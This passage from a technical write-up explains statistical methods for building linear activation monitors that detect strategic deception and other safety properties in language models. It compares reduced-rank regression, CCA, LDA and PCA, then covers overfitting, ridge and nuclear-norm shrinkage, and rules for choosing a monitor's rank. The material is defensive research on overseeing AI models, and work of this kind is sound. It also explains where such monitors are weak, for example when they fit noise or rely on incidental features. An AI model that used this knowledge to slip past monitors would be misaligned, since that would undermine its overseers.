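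The weighting has no effect in three cases. With a single label, Γ is a scalar. With r = c, nothing is dropped, so the least-squares fit is the solution under any weights. If the labels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ_Y is a multiple of the identity. The two-label example is close to this last case. If the errors of its two labels are uncorrelated, the canonical correlations are 0.66 and 0.19, and the weighting moves the leading direction only from (0.99, 0.16) to (0.99, 0.14).

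With one common and one rare label the order reverses. The squared canonical correlations are 0.2 and 0.8, so CCA keeps the direction for the rare label. Settings between the two methods are also possible. Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues (2020), in *A simple normative network approximates local non-Hebbian learning in the cortex*, use the weights

Γ = (sΣ_Y + (1 − s)I)⁻¹,

which give RRR at s = 0 and CCA at s = 1. The scale is less even than it looks. Because 0/1 labels have variances of at most 0.25, the identity term dominates over most of the range, and in this example the rare label's direction comes first only when s exceeds about 0.92.

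Treating labels equally makes CCA sensitive to noise in the rare ones. In a sample of 1,000 responses, a 2% label has only 20 positive examples, so its estimated direction is noisy. Dividing by the label's small variance then gives that noise as much weight as the signal of a common label. Sample correlations are also too high when there are few examples. Wu and Pillow add that a canonical pair can be highly correlated and still account for little of the variation in the labels. However, Γ can be any positive definite matrix, so a builder can set it according to how serious a miss on each label would be. For a safety monitor, that seems a better basis for the weights than the raw variances or their inverses.

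### Mutually exclusive classes

When every example belongs to exactly one of K classes, CCA on the class columns gives the directions of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), as *Designing various component analysis at will* (2012) notes. The reason also shows how RRR treats small classes. Let pⱼ be the share of examples in class j, μⱼ its mean activation and μ the overall mean. The covariance between the activations and the column for class j is pⱼ(μⱼ − μ). Both methods then solve an equation of the form

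Mu = ρ²Σ_X u,

in which ρ² is the eigenvalue that ranks the directions. They differ only in the matrix M:

- For CCA, M = Σⱼ pⱼ(μⱼ − μ)(μⱼ − μ)ᵀ, the covariance between the classes.
- For RRR, M = Σⱼ pⱼ²(μⱼ − μ)(μⱼ − μ)ᵀ.

Σ_X is the sum of the covariance between the classes and the covariance Σ_w within them. Substituting this into the CCA equation gives Mu = [ρ²/(1 − ρ²)]Σ_w u, which is LDA's own equation, with the same directions in the same order. (Σ_Y has no inverse here until the builder drops one of the K class columns or uses a pseudo-inverse.)

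CCA weights each class by its share of the data, while RRR weights it by the square of that share. A class that makes up 2% of the data therefore counts 1/25 as much as one that makes up half in CCA, and 1/625 as much in RRR. If all the classes are the same size, the two methods' matrices are proportional and the methods agree, so balancing the training set has the same effect on the directions as changing the weights. The two sets of directions also span the same space when the builder keeps all K − 1 of them.

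*Cross-validation in high-dimensional spaces* (2018) describes the same correction in another way. With several classes, regression on class columns is equivalent to LDA if the fit also chooses the numerical score for each class, but not if the scores are fixed at 0 and 1, as in ordinary regression.

### Ranking by label variance or by activation variance

RRR, CCA and principal component analysis (PCA) decompose different matrices:

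| Method | Matrix decomposed | What ranks the directions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Σ_X | Variance of the activations |
| RRR | Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY | Variance of the predicted labels |
| CCA | Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2) | Correlation with the labels |

PCA and RRR can give very different results, as a change to the two-label example shows. If the variance of activation dimension 2 rises from 1 to 9 and the coefficients stay the same, the predictable variance becomes 0.36 for label 1 and 0.52 for label 2. The first principal component is then dimension 2, which label 1 does not depend on. A monitor restricted to that component predicts none of the variance of label 1 and 0.36 of the variance of label 2, or 41% of the predictable total. RRR at rank 1 predicts 0.24 and 0.46, or 79%. Truncating the coefficients instead of the fitted labels would give 73%.

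PCA needs no labels, so a builder can compute principal components from any amount of ordinary chat, and the components cannot fit labelling errors in a few hundred examples. RRR directions can fit those errors because RRR chooses them using the labels. A monitor that predicts five labels can have at most five RRR directions, but it can keep 100 principal components. A builder can combine the methods by reducing activations to k principal components and then fitting RRR on those components.

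### A comparison on brain activity

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, compared the two methods on language model activations, with human brain activity rather than a safety property as the target. They used recordings from electrodes inside the skull for people listening to a podcast or watching a film, and functional MRI for people hearing stories. Paris and Finn computed activations from the transcripts at five depths of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large, with an untrained GPT-2 as a control.

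Paris and Finn fitted a ridge regression from activations to brain responses, decomposed the fitted responses and kept the leading directions, as in ridge RRR. They then projected the activations onto these directions, fitted a new ridge regression and measured the correlation between its predictions and held-out responses. They refitted and tested principal components of the same activations in the same way. They summarised each curve of performance against rank by the smallest rank that reached 99% of maximum performance. The rank had to meet this threshold at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the recording sites, so that a few easily predicted sites could not determine the result.

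RRR reached that level with tens of directions in all three datasets (a mean of 20 for the podcast), while PCA generally needed hundreds. The RRR counts are 1–3% of the models' activation dimensions, and the low-rank fits often predicted held-out responses better than a ridge regression on all dimensions. Reducing the dimensions with PCA did not improve prediction in this way, so the gain came from which directions RRR kept, not just from keeping fewer.

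The advantage partly held on new participants and datasets. With tens of dimensions, directions fitted to all participants but one worked for the remaining participant. Across datasets, transferred RRR directions recovered performance more slowly than directions fitted to the new dataset, but faster than transferred principal components for every pair of datasets. In both tests, Paris and Finn refitted the final regression on the new responses, which would not be possible for a kind of deception without labelled examples.

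The figure of 20 is no guide to the rank of a safety monitor, because the regressions had between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of recording sites as targets. That many targets put almost no limit on the rank, whereas five safety labels would cap it at five. Paris and Finn raise the possibility that the rank was low because the recordings contain too little signal to reveal more directions. The comparison with PCA is more relevant to monitors, because it shows that the directions of greatest variance in real language-model activations can be an inefficient basis for predicting something else.

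RRR also picked up correlates of its target. Audio loudness was easier to decode from the RRR directions than from the same number of principal components, although the language models had received only text. Paris and Finn conclude that the directions probably carry linguistic features that vary with loudness and help predict responses to speech. RRR directions could pick up incidental features of a deception training set in the same way.

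## Overfitting and shrinkage when examples are few

RRR and CCA choose directions by how well they fit the labels, but when the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear monitor can fit even random labels. A close fit on the training data is then weak evidence that a direction has anything to do with deception. A builder can reduce the number of dimensions before fitting, or keep them all and shrink the coefficients towards zero.

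### Separating random labels

A linear monitor can separate its training set if some hyperplane has all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 how often this is possible for n points in d dimensions, provided the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line. The share of the 2ⁿ possible labellings that a hyperplane can separate equals the probability of at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

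Four points on a line (d = 1) have 16 labellings, for example, and a single cut-off separates 8 of them. The probability of at most one head in three tosses is also one half. Two cases matter for monitors:

- If n is at most d + 1, a hyperplane can separate every labelling, because n − 1 tosses cannot give more than d heads.
- If n = 2(d + 1), it can separate exactly half of them, because 2d + 1 tosses are as likely to give at most d heads as at most d tails.

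With 4,096 dimensions, any labelling of up to 4,097 examples is linearly separable. The share of labellings that are separable then falls from 98.5% at 8,000 examples to 50% at 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400. The strategic-deception training set has fewer than 4,097 examples, whether counted as 612 responses or as about 3,700 activations.

Reducing the activations to 100 principal components lowers the two limits to 101 and 202 examples. The chance of separating 612 randomly labelled responses is then practically zero, so a perfect fit would show a real difference between the classes, though possibly an incidental one.

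### How much correlation noise produces

Noise also inflates fits that fall short of perfect separation. Suppose that the activations have no relation to the label. After centring, the n labels form a vector in a space of n − 1 dimensions, and least squares projects this vector onto the d-dimensional subspace that the activations span. The label vector has no preferred direction, so each of the n − 1 axes holds the same share of its squared length on average. The expected squared correlation between scores and labels is therefore

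d/(n − 1).

If a linear probe with d inputs is fitted by least squares to n examples with random labels, its expected R² on the training data is about d/n. With d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, this is 0.82, a correlation of about 0.9 between the probe's predictions and the random labels. With 100 principal components as inputs instead, the expected R² is 0.02.

The second figure holds only if the builder chooses the components without looking at the labels. If the builder instead picked the 100 of the 4,096 components that correlate best with random labels, the expected squared correlation would be about 0.14, seven times as high. The final regression would have the same number of coefficients, but selecting components by their correlation with the labels also fits noise.

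Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression*, treat this effect in general. They measure a method's complexity by its degrees of freedom,

df = Σᵢ cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)/σ²,

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value for label yᵢ and σ² is the variance of the noise. The more closely the fitted values follow noise in the labels, the larger this sum. For a one-label regression on k principal components it equals k. For RRR it can differ considerably from the number of free coefficients, because the method uses the labels to find its directions.

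Cover's theorem and the noise formula both assume independent examples. Six tokens from one response share a label and tend to have similar activations, so 3,700 activations from 612 responses protect less against overfitting than 3,700 separate responses would. A builder can measure the effect by shuffling labels between whole responses and refitting the monitor.

### Canonical correlations in high dimensions

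With several labels, noise inflates the canonical correlations as well. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (Song, Schreier and colleagues, 2016) proves that keeping more principal components before CCA can raise the estimated correlations but never lower them. After the reduction, the sample correlations are the singular values of a matrix with one row for each component kept from one dataset and one column for each component kept from the other, and adding a row or column cannot lower any of these values.

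Song and colleagues simulated 30 examples with 20 dimensions on each side. The two sides shared three signals, with true correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and each side also had two stronger signals unrelated to the other side. Without any reduction, 10 of the 20 sample correlations would equal exactly 1, because the number of such correlations is the amount by which the two sides' combined dimensions (40) exceed the number of examples (30). Keeping more than five components per side overestimated all the correlations, and keeping fewer than five underestimated the three real ones. Five was best because the two unrelated signals had the most variance and came first among the components, ahead of the three shared signals. Song and colleagues point out that the common practice of keeping a fixed share of the variance, such as 70%, works only in specific situations.

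When there are far more dimensions than examples, variance may determine which directions canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can find. Lee (2016), in *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, studies CCA with a fixed number of examples and a growing number of dimensions, using a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse. If the variance of the first principal component grows fast enough, the estimated canonical direction converges to that component, whether or not it is the true canonical direction. If the variance grows more slowly, the estimate ends up at right angles to the true direction.

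More examples do not solve the problem if the dimensions grow with them. In *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026) let the number of variables in both sets grow in proportion to the number of examples, and find that the estimated canonical variables do not converge to the true ones. With 8,000 examples, 1,000 dimensions on one side, 1,500 on the other and a true squared correlation of 0.49, their formulas give a sample squared correlation of about 0.66. The estimated variables, which correspond to a monitor's scores, lie at angles of 25° and 28° to the true ones. If the true squared correlation were below about 0.18, the largest sample correlation would not stand out from those that noise produces.

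A monitor has thousands of dimensions on the activation side but only a few labels. Bykhovskaya and Gorin find that the variable on the small side is then estimated consistently, while the one on the large side still is not. The builder can therefore learn which combination of labels is predictable, but not exactly which activation direction predicts it. If the number of labels is negligible compared with n, their formulas simplify to

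sample squared correlation = ρ² + (1 − ρ²)d/n,

sin²θ = (1 − ρ²)/(1 + (n/d − 1)ρ²),

where ρ² is the true squared correlation and θ is the angle between the estimated and the true scores on the training examples. At ρ² = 0 the first formula gives d/n, which is nearly the value for pure noise. Their theorem requires signals whose moments match those of a normal distribution up to the fourth. A 0/1 label does not meet this condition, so for monitors the results are approximate.

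With n = 5,000, d = 4,096 and ρ² = 0.36, the squared correlation on the training data is about 0.88, and the scores are 50° away from the true ones. On new examples, errors in the least-squares coefficients add a variance of about (1 − ρ²)d/(n − d − 1) = 2.9 to the scores, while the real signal has a variance of 0.36. The squared correlation with new labels is then 0.36²/(0.36 + 2.9), or about 0.04. Using 100 principal components would raise this to 0.16, even if they kept only half of the predictable variance.

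### When fewer dimensions give higher accuracy

The same trade-off applies to classification accuracy. Suppose two classes of equal size are normally distributed, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions, and their means are a distance D apart. The monitor uses the difference between the sample means in k dimensions and places its threshold halfway between those means.

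Each class has n/2 examples, so the estimated difference has an error variance of 4/n per dimension, or 4k/n in total. Its squared length is then about D² + 4k/n, while its inner product with the true difference is about D². The average scores of the two classes are D² apart, and scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(D² + 4k/n). The accuracy on new examples is therefore about

Φ(D² / (2√(D² + 4k/n))),

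where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

Suppose D² = 9, which limits accuracy to 93.3% even with unlimited data. Suppose also that 20 dimensions, chosen without the labels, keep 80% of D², or 7.2. The 80% is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement from a language model.

| Examples n | Accuracy with all 4,096 dimensions | Accuracy with 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
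| 200 | 68% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 91% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 91% |

The two monitors are equally accurate at about 7,200 examples. The small monitor is more accurate with fewer examples, because the noise from the larger monitor's 4,076 extra dimensions does more harm than losing a fifth of D². It hardly improves beyond 7,200 examples, because its remaining errors come from what the reduction removed.

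The assumed share of D² that the 20 dimensions keep matters much more when data are plentiful. To match the full monitor, they need to keep only 36% at 1,000 examples but 96.5% at 50,000. Twenty dimensions chosen at random would keep only about 0.5%, which would give the small monitor an accuracy of 52% at 1,000 examples. Reducing the dimensions with principal components therefore helps only if the difference between the classes lies largely along directions in which activations vary a lot.

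The formula also favors the large monitor, because it assumes that every direction has the same known variance. LDA has to estimate the within-class covariance, which multiplies the argument of Φ by about √(1 − k/n) when n exceeds k. With 5,000 examples and all 4,096 dimensions, LDA's accuracy would be 71%, compared with 90% for the difference of means. With 20 dimensions, the factor is close to 1, so LDA loses almost no accuracy.

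### Ridge regression as a gradual choice of components

Ridge regression adds the penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error. It is the same penalty that the strategic-deception probe adds to its logistic loss. Its effect is easiest to see along the principal components of the training activations. If sⱼ² is the sum of squared scores on component j, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient for that component by

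sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ).

Reduction to k principal components also uses factors, but they are 1 for the first k components and 0 for the rest. For three components with sⱼ² of 9,000, 1,000 and 10, and λ = 1,000, the ridge factors are 0.90, 0.50 and 0.01, while keeping two components gives 1, 1 and 0. The factors sum to the degrees of freedom, which are 1.41 for ridge and 2 for the reduction. Ridge can therefore keep all 4,096 dimensions and still fit as little noise as a regression on a few dozen components.

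Ridge with one binary label gives the LDA direction when λ = 0, provided there are enough examples to compute it. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means, so λ controls how much the monitor corrects for the covariance of the activations. Neither extreme is always better. The difference of means performs much better in the case with 5,000 examples, but Naowarat and colleagues found it far less accurate than LDA on fine-tuned BERT.

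Ridge shares the main weakness of principal components, because it shrinks low-variance directions the most, and those may be the useful ones. Rescaling each activation dimension to variance 1, as is done for many probes, changes which directions ridge shrinks the most. Ordinary least squares gives the same predictions with or without rescaling, so the choice matters only when there is a penalty.

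With several labels, ridge RRR adds a limit on the rank. *Reduced Rank Ridge Regression and Its Kernel Extensions* (Mukherjee and Zhu, 2011) shows how to fit it by running ordinary RRR on the data plus d artificial examples, which have activations √λ·I and labels of 0. The solution is exact only if the singular value decomposition includes the fitted labels of the artificial examples.

Their simulations had 100 examples, 50 input dimensions and 20 outputs. The combination of ridge and a rank limit had the lowest error under all three structures they tried for the true coefficients:

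- With a single nonzero singular value, both methods with a rank limit beat ridge alone.
- With half of the singular values nonzero, the combination had its largest advantage over either method alone.
- With all singular values equal, RRR without ridge did much worse than ridge alone.

When the inputs were strongly correlated, ridge alone came close to the best method. It was also a close second on data from a simulated chemical reactor, with 56 examples, 22 inputs and 6 outputs. Language-model activations are also strongly correlated, so a rank limit may add little to a well-tuned ridge penalty. However, none of these simulations used activations.

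### The nuclear norm

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. A monitor with this penalty minimises

‖Y − XB‖² + λ Σⱼ σⱼ(B).

If the activation dimensions are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the penalty subtracts the same amount from every singular value of the least-squares coefficients and sets any that would become negative to zero. For example, subtracting 2 from singular values of 10, 3 and 1 gives 8, 1 and 0. The fit then has rank 2, although the builder did not specify a rank.

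Mukherjee and colleagues group such methods with RRR in one family. Each method multiplies the singular values of the fitted labels by factors between 0 and 1, with no factor larger than the one before it. A rank limit of r sets the first r factors to 1 and the others to 0. In the example, the nuclear norm gives 0.8, 0.33 and 0, so it also shrinks the strongest direction by a fifth. A smaller λ would distort that direction less but keep more weak ones, which helps explain why the penalty tends to overestimate the rank. An adaptive version applies the penalty to the singular values of XB instead of B and has a closed-form solution even when the activation dimensions are correlated.

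None of this adds anything beyond ridge for a monitor with one label. Its coefficient matrix is a single column, whose only singular value is the column's length. Penalising that length gives the same set of possible monitors as ridge, with different values of λ.

### Shrinking the canonical directions

Breiman and Friedman (1997), in *Predicting Multivariate Responses in Multiple Linear Regression*, introduced curds and whey, a method closely related to CCA. It first fits each label by least squares and then regresses the labels on the fitted values, so that each label's prediction can use information from related labels. In canonical coordinates, the second step scales each canonical direction by its own factor.

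Cross-validation gives a formula for the factor. Let c² now be the sample squared correlation of one canonical pair, y its label combination scaled to variance 1, and q = k/n. The fitted values ŷ then have variance c², and so does their covariance with y. Generalised cross-validation approximates the prediction for example i from a fit without that example by

(ŷᵢ − q·yᵢ)/(1 − q).

The numerator removes the average influence that an example's own label has on its fitted value. The factor f that best predicts y from these corrected values is their covariance with y divided by their variance:

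f = (1 − q)(c² − q) / ((1 − q)²c² + q²(1 − c²)).

The factor is zero when c² = q, or k/n, which is almost exactly k/(n − 1), the average squared correlation that noise produces. Below that value the formula gives a negative factor, so it makes sense to set it to zero. This removes any direction that fits the labels no better than noise does on average.

With 100 components and 5,000 examples, q (the ratio of components to examples) is 0.02. After shrinkage, a direction with a sample squared correlation c² of 0.36 keeps 96% of its size, while one with c² = 0.04 keeps about half. With all 4,096 dimensions, q is 0.82. The direction with a true squared correlation of 0.36 then has c² = 0.88, which would suggest an excellent monitor if taken at face value, but it keeps only 11% of its size after shrinkage.

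The cut-off at k/n lets some noise through when there are several labels, because the leading canonical correlation is the largest of several noisy values. For five random labels, 100 components and 5,000 examples, Bykhovskaya and Gorin's formula for the upper edge of the noise gives a squared correlation of about 0.03. A noise direction at that edge is therefore multiplied by 0.33 rather than removed.

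In simulations, Breiman and Friedman found curds-and-whey more accurate than earlier methods, including partial least squares. It reduced errors substantially when the labels were correlated and did not increase them when they were uncorrelated. Mukherjee and Zhu later found their combination of ridge and a rank limit more accurate than curds-and-whey in their own simulations. The curds-and-whey factors require more examples than input dimensions, because otherwise the sample correlations all equal 1 and contain no information. A builder with 612 responses would first have to reduce the activations to fewer than 612 dimensions. With a single label, f rescales the score without changing how it ranks responses, so the AUROC stays the same.

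### Why shrinkage can replace a choice of rank

A choice of rank forces every direction to be kept in full or dropped. Suppose a direction has a true coefficient of size θ, and its estimate has an error variance of v. Keeping the estimate gives an expected squared error of v, and dropping it gives θ². Multiplying it by θ²/(θ² + v) gives

θ²v/(θ² + v),

which is smaller than both. If θ² and v are equal, shrinkage halves the error of either hard choice. If one is a hundred times the other, it improves on the better choice by only 1%.

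The gain is thus largest for borderline directions. The choice of rank is also least stable for these directions, because a few different training examples can move one across the cut-off and change the monitor's scores abruptly. With gradual factors, a small change in the data changes the scores only slightly.

Ridge on all d dimensions can replace the choice of k for a monitor with one label, and the nuclear norm or the canonical factors can replace the choice of r for a monitor with several. A builder must still set λ for ridge or the nuclear norm, usually by cross-validation, but a small error in λ changes many factors slightly instead of removing a direction. The true θ is also unknown, and errors in estimating the factors cancel part of the gain. If a few directions are strong and the rest are pure noise, a hard limit on the number of directions can do better, as it did in Mukherjee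 and Zhu's simulations with one nonzero singular value.

Shrinkage reduces errors caused by having too few examples. It does little to keep a monitor from relying on incidental features, because these can be strong and consistent in the training data, and a penalty tuned on held-out examples from the same source will tend to preserve them.

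## Rules for choosing the rank

A builder can choose the rank only when a monitor has several labels. With twelve labels covering various kinds of deception, refusal and harmful intent, for example, the rank r can be anything from 1 to 12. Statisticians have devised several rules for choosing r, mostly for data with normally distributed errors, which 0/1 labels do not have.

### Bartlett's sequential test

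Maurice Bartlett's test, from 1938, asks whether the canonical correlations that remain after the first s could all be noise. With activations reduced to k dimensions, it works as follows:

1. Start with s = 0.
2. Compute L = −(n − (k + c + 3)/2) · Σ ln(1 − ρ̂ᵢ²), where ρ̂ᵢ is the i-th sample correlation and the sum runs over i > s.
3. Compare L with a chi-squared distribution with (k − s)(c − s) degrees of freedom, which L approximately follows if the remaining true correlations are zero.
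4. If L is above the critical value, add 1 to s and repeat. Otherwise stop and set r = s.

Bing and Wegkamp (2017) point out in *Adaptive Estimation of the Rank of the Coefficient Matrix* that the same statistic tests the rank in reduced-rank regression.

The rank is easy to choose when the correlations are strong. In a simulated example from Uurtio and colleagues, with four variables on one side and three on the other, L is 296.82, 154.56 and 70.95 at the three steps. The critical values at the 1% level are about 26, 17 and 9, so all three correlations are significant. The choice is less clear in, for example, a case with 1,000 examples, 50 principal components, three labels and squared correlations of 0.30, 0.09 and 0.04. At s = 1, L is 131. The critical value is 122 at the 5% level, which gives rank 2, and 133 at the 1% level, which gives rank 1.

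The chi-squared approximation assumes normal data and a fixed number of dimensions, as *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) states. He, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio Test in Multivariate Linear Regression*, worked out how fast the dimensions can grow before it fails. For the first step of the test, with Bartlett's correction, the quantity

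√(ck) · (c² + k²)/n²

has to be close to zero. With 5,000 examples and twelve labels it is 0.014 for 100 principal components and about 149 for all 4,096 dimensions, so the test is usable only after reduction. In the related problem of choosing the number of factors in factor analysis, the usual error of such tests is to find too many, according to *A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2020).

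The test can also miss real directions. He and colleagues show that it loses power when the dimensions grow with n and the signal lies in only a few directions, because the statistic averages over all directions. Keeping too few principal components has the same effect.

Song and colleagues therefore choose k and the number of correlated directions together. They run the test for every k up to a limit and take the largest number of correlated directions it finds. In a simulation with three shared signals, 50 examples and 100 dimensions on each side, the test tends to find only two signals with four components, because those components miss one. With 25 components, the chi-squared approximation no longer holds. Taking the largest estimate is safe only if the approximation holds for every k in the search, because a single false positive can determine the result.

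### The Rank Selection Criterion

Bunea and colleagues replace the sequence of tests with one threshold. Their Rank Selection Criterion minimises

‖Y − XB‖² + μ · rank(B).

Dropping direction j adds σⱼ² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by μ, where σⱼ is the jth singular value of the fitted labels Ŷ. The solution is therefore ordinary reduced-rank regression that keeps every direction with σⱼ ≥ √μ.

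The threshold has to exceed what noise alone would produce. Let σ, without a subscript, be the standard deviation of the errors. Least squares projects the errors onto the space that the activations span, where they behave like a matrix of independent noise with rank(X) rows and c columns. The largest singular value of such a matrix is on average at most

σ(√c + √rank(X)).

The chance of exceeding this by σt is at most e^(−t²/2). (The paper's m, n and p are n, c and d here.) In their simulations, Bunea and colleagues set μ = 2S²(c + rank(X)), where S² estimates σ² from the residuals of the least-squares fit.

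With twelve labels and 5,000 examples, the noise level is about 67σ for all 4,096 dimensions and 13σ for 100 principal components. The thresholds used in the simulations would be about 91σ and 15σ. A direction that predicts 20% of the variance of some label combination has a true singular value of 0.5σ × √5,000, or 35σ. Noise adds roughly rank(X) · σ² to the square of this value, so the fitted singular value is about 73σ with all dimensions and 37σ with 100 components. The rule therefore keeps the direction only if the activations are first reduced to 100 components. If those components retained only a twentieth of the direction's predictable variance, the fitted value would be about 13σ, and the rule would drop the direction even after the reduction.

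Bunea and colleagues also bound the error of a fit with rank r. Up to constant factors, the expected squared error in the predictions is at most

(sum of squared true singular values left out) + σ²r(c + rank(X)).

Each extra direction thus carries a penalty of about 4,108σ² in the full space and 112σ² after reduction, or 0.82σ² and 0.022σ² per example. The 20% direction contributes 0.25σ² per example, so it is worth keeping only after reduction. The criterion comes within a constant factor of the best trade-off between the two terms without needing to know the true rank.

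The criterion's typical error is choosing too low a rank when signals are weak. In simulations with 100 examples, 25 inputs, 25 outputs and a true rank of 10, it found the exact rank in every run when the signal was strong. With the weakest signal and strongly correlated inputs, it chose a median rank of 6. The nuclear-norm penalty, tuned for prediction, gave a median of 12 in that case and up to 20 in others. It still predicted better than the criterion when the signal was weakest, so the rule that estimates rank more accurately is not always better for building a monitor.

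### When the threshold is wrong

If there are at least as many activation dimensions as examples, as with 612 responses and 4,096-dimensional activations, rank(X) normally equals n (or n − 1 after centring). Least squares then reproduces the labels exactly, so Ŷ = Y, and the singular values in the rule are those of the label matrix. The rule would choose the same rank if random numbers replaced the activations. The residuals are all zero, so the builder cannot estimate σ from them.

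The noise level also depends on the assumption that all errors are independent and have the same variance. Labels of 0 and 1 have unequal error variances when some labels are much rarer than others. Suppose six of the twelve labels apply to half of the examples and six to 2%, and none is related to the activations. The average error variance is about 0.135, which gives a threshold of 5.5 with 100 components. Noise in the six common labels alone produces a largest singular value of about 6.2, so the rule would probably count a direction where there is none. For a rare label, the threshold is 2.6 times what it should be given that label's own noise.

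Scaling every label to variance 1 removes most of this problem but leaves the errors correlated. If an example can belong to only one class, an error that raises one class's column tends to go with an error that lowers another's. When two classes cover nearly all the examples, their errors are almost exact opposites, so the difference between the two columns has up to twice the noise variance that the rule assumes. Whitening the labels, as canonical correlation analysis does, corrects for both unequal variances and correlations, provided the builder first drops one column from each set of mutually exclusive classes. Even whitened errors do not fully satisfy the rule's assumption, because the variance of a 0/1 label still depends on how likely the label is for a given activation.

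### Self-tuning when the noise is unknown

In simulations by Bing and Wegkamp, no single constant in μ worked well for every true rank. Small constants gave too many directions when the true rank was low, and large ones needed a stronger signal. Their alternative chooses the r that minimises

‖Y − Ŷᵣ‖² / (nc − λr),

where Ŷᵣ is the best approximation of Ŷ with rank r. At the solution, the formula's own value serves as the estimate of σ², so the builder does not have to supply one. The tuning proceeds in steps:

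1. Set λ slightly above 2(√c + √rank(X))², which is high enough to make an excessive rank very unlikely.
2. Find the r that minimises the formula.
3. Use this r as a lower bound on the true rank, which justifies a smaller λ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until r stops changing.

The selected rank can only rise from one round to the next. Bing and Wegkamp prove that, for normal errors, the probability that it exceeds the true rank goes to zero as the dimensions grow. In their simulations, the repeated version needed a signal about as large as the noise level to recover the true rank, while a single round needed one about twice as large. When the signal was below 0.8 times the noise level, every method they compared failed to recover the rank. The typical error is again missing weak directions.

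The denominator must stay positive, which limits r to about nc/λ. With twelve labels, 5,000 examples and all 4,096 dimensions, λ starts near 9,100 and the first round can select at most six directions. With 100 components, λ starts near 363 and the limit has no effect.

The method still selects a rank when rank(X) = n, and in simulations it usually selected the true one. But those simulations generated the labels from the inputs, so structure in the labels was also evidence about the inputs. For a monitor, Ŷ would again equal Y, so a rank of 3 would show only that the twelve labels have three main patterns.

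### Cross-validation

Cross-validation directly measures how well monitors of each rank predict examples they were not fitted on. The builder divides the examples into, for example, five parts, fits a monitor of each rank on four of them, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The builder then chooses the rank with the lowest average error. This method requires no model of the errors, and the builder can replace squared error with AUROC or the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

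Cross-validation requires the parts to be independent, so all tokens from one response belong in the same part, as do both responses of an honest–deceptive pair. Any step that uses the labels must use only the training parts. Bing and Wegkamp note that no theory guarantees that cross-validation finds the right rank, especially when the examples are not independent draws from one distribution.

*Stability Approach to Regularization Selection for Reduced-Rank Regression* (Wen, Wang and Jiang, 2022) compared it with other rules in 500 simulated datasets per setting. The table shows the percentage of datasets in which each rule chose the correct rank, too low a rank or too high a rank, with 500 examples, 25 inputs, 25 outputs and a true rank of 10. The signal is the smallest true singular value divided by the largest singular value from noise. AIC and BIC, the Akaike and Bayesian information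 criteria, add a penalty for the number of free coefficients to a measure of fit.

| Rule | Signal 1.07: correct / low / high | Signal 2.14: correct / low / high |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 81 / 4 / 15 | 86 / 0 / 14 |
| BIC | 17 / 83 / 0 | 87 / 13 / 0 |
| Cross-validation | 80 / 5 / 15 | 87 / 0 / 13 |
| Stability selection | 63 / 37 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 |

Cross-validation tends to choose too many directions, and a stronger signal hardly helps. This is probably because one extra direction adds so little test error that chance differences between the parts of the data can hide it. The mistake therefore does little harm to a monitor's accuracy, but it matters to anyone who wants to count directions. A common remedy is to take the smallest rank whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. In a second setting, with 80 examples and 100 inputs and outputs, cross-validation did better, choosing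 the correct rank in about 99% of datasets once the signal was around 2, while AIC chose too high a rank in about half.

### Stability selection

Wen and colleagues propose choosing a rank that is stable across subsamples of the data. They draw 100 random subsamples, each containing 70% of the examples, and estimate the rank in each one over a range of penalties. They increase the penalty from the smallest value until the estimated ranks have almost zero variance, then refit on all the data with that penalty. The search has to start with the smallest penalty because a very large one also gives zero variance, but with a useless rank of 0 in every subsample.

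The method rarely chooses too high a rank, but it misses weak directions because it requires each direction to be detectable in 70% of the data. It chose too low a rank in 37% of datasets at the lowest signal in the table.

Wen and colleagues prove that their method finds the true rank in large samples, but the proof does not cover the settings they recommend. It requires the product of two quantities to approach zero: the fourth power of the smaller of c and rank(X), and the fraction of the data in each subsample. For twelve labels the fourth power is 20,736, so a subsample drawn from 5,000 examples would have to contain less than one example just to bring the product down to 1. The simulations are therefore the better evidence for the method, and they used normally distributed errors. An incidental feature present throughout the training set would also look stable, because every subsample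 would contain it.

### Permuting the labels

A permutation test estimates the noise from the builder's own data. The builder shuffles the rows of Y, which gives each example another example's full set of labels, then refits the model and records the largest canonical correlation. After a thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of these correlations that are at least as large as the original. Shuffling whole rows preserves how common each label is and which labels occur together, so the test does not require label errors to be normal or independent.

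A permutation test requires examples that are interchangeable when activations and labels are unrelated, so all tokens in a response must receive the same shuffled label. In the strategic-deception training set, the shuffle should swap labels at random within each honest–deceptive pair.

The simple version is valid only for the first correlation. Wang, Smallwood and colleagues (2018), in *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack*, describe a study of about 500 people that used permutation to test the links between brain connectivity and behaviour and found one significant pair of directions. For later pairs, Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis*, show that the shuffled data still contain variation which the earlier pairs have already explained. They correct this in steps:

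1. Compute all canonical pairs, and keep the activation directions that belong to no pair as well.
2. To test pair s + 1, remove the first s pairs from both sides, shuffle what remains and recompute the correlations.
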